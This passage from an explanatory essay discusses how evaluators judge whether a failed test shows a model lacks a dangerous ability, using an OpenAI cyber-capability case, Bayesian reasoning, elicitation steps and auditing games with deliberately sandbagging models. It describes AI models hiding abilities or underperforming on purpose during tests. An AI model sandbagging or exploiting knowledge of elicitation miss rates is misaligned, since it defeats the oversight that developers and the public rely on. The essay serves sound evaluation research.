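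OpenAI faced a harder decision a month later. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), it announced that, based on recent evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

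After gathering more evidence, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, that the model did meet the threshold. If it had treated the lack of proof in early August as evidence of safety, it would have had to reverse that judgment within a month. The case shows why a third verdict besides "able" and "unable" is useful, though one case cannot show how often such suspicions turn out to be right.

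Caution of this kind takes extra resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

### Suspicion without limit

If a critic explains every failure by saying that the model was hiding its ability, no test result could count against the claim that the model has it. In terms of Bayes' rule, the critic has set the miss rate at 100%, so a failure leaves the probability unchanged. A failure should not raise the probability either. The testers in the auditing game came close to that mistake when they took the limits of Yew, a harmless model, as a sign of sandbagging.

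A sceptic who puts every success after fine-tuning down to the training can be just as hard to refute.

A suspicion about why a model failed is useful if the evaluator can remove the suspected cause. Suppose a model fails under an ordinary prompt, and the evaluator then thinks there is a 70% chance that it lacks the ability, a 10% chance that it is indifferent, a 10% chance that it is refusing, and a 10% chance that it is sandbagging.

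1. The evaluator makes a clear and forceful request. If this would certainly have moved an indifferent model and the model still fails, the chance of inability rises to 78%.
2. The evaluator tests a helpful-only version. If it never refuses but fails too, the chance rises to 88%.
3. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on correct answers. If this would have exposed nine sandbagging models in ten and the score stays low, the chance rises to about 99%.

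Real methods are less reliable than the first two steps assume, and a method that works on one kind of model may not work on another. But the suspicion should weaken each time the evaluator removes a possible cause of failure and the model still fails. A critic who invents a new cause after every failure and remains just as suspicious is ignoring what the previous steps showed. The critic could reasonably propose a new cause if it has some independent support, such as a record of the model discussing the test in its reasoning.

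Thorough elicitation also takes time from other safety work. Anthropic once required a comprehensive assessment every three months, but found that this forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. It lengthened the interval to six months in 2024. A developer may have several risks to assess in the EU code's 20 business days. The code therefore lets developers skip external evaluation of a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks than the earlier one, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. This saves effort where a dangerous ability is already unlikely, although a model that underperformed on the benchmarks might qualify wrongly.

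How much testing is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a model with a certain ability would cause $10 billion of expected harm if released with light safeguards, and full safeguards would prevent this harm at a cost of $50 million. The developer should use full safeguards unless the chance that the model has the ability is below 0.5%. If that chance was 10% before testing, a failed test can justify light safeguards only if its miss rate is below about 4.5%.

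To show with 95% confidence that a method misses so rarely, researchers would have to try it on about 65 models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden, and recover the abilities every time. The two auditing games included four sandbagging models in total. Even 65 successes would be reassuring only if models that hid abilities on their own did so in much the same way as the researchers had. In this example, the developer would do better to pay for the safeguards than to rely on the failed test. If the prior were one in a thousand, as it might be for a small and much weaker model, the chance would already be below 0.5% and the developer could reasonably skip the extra elicitation.
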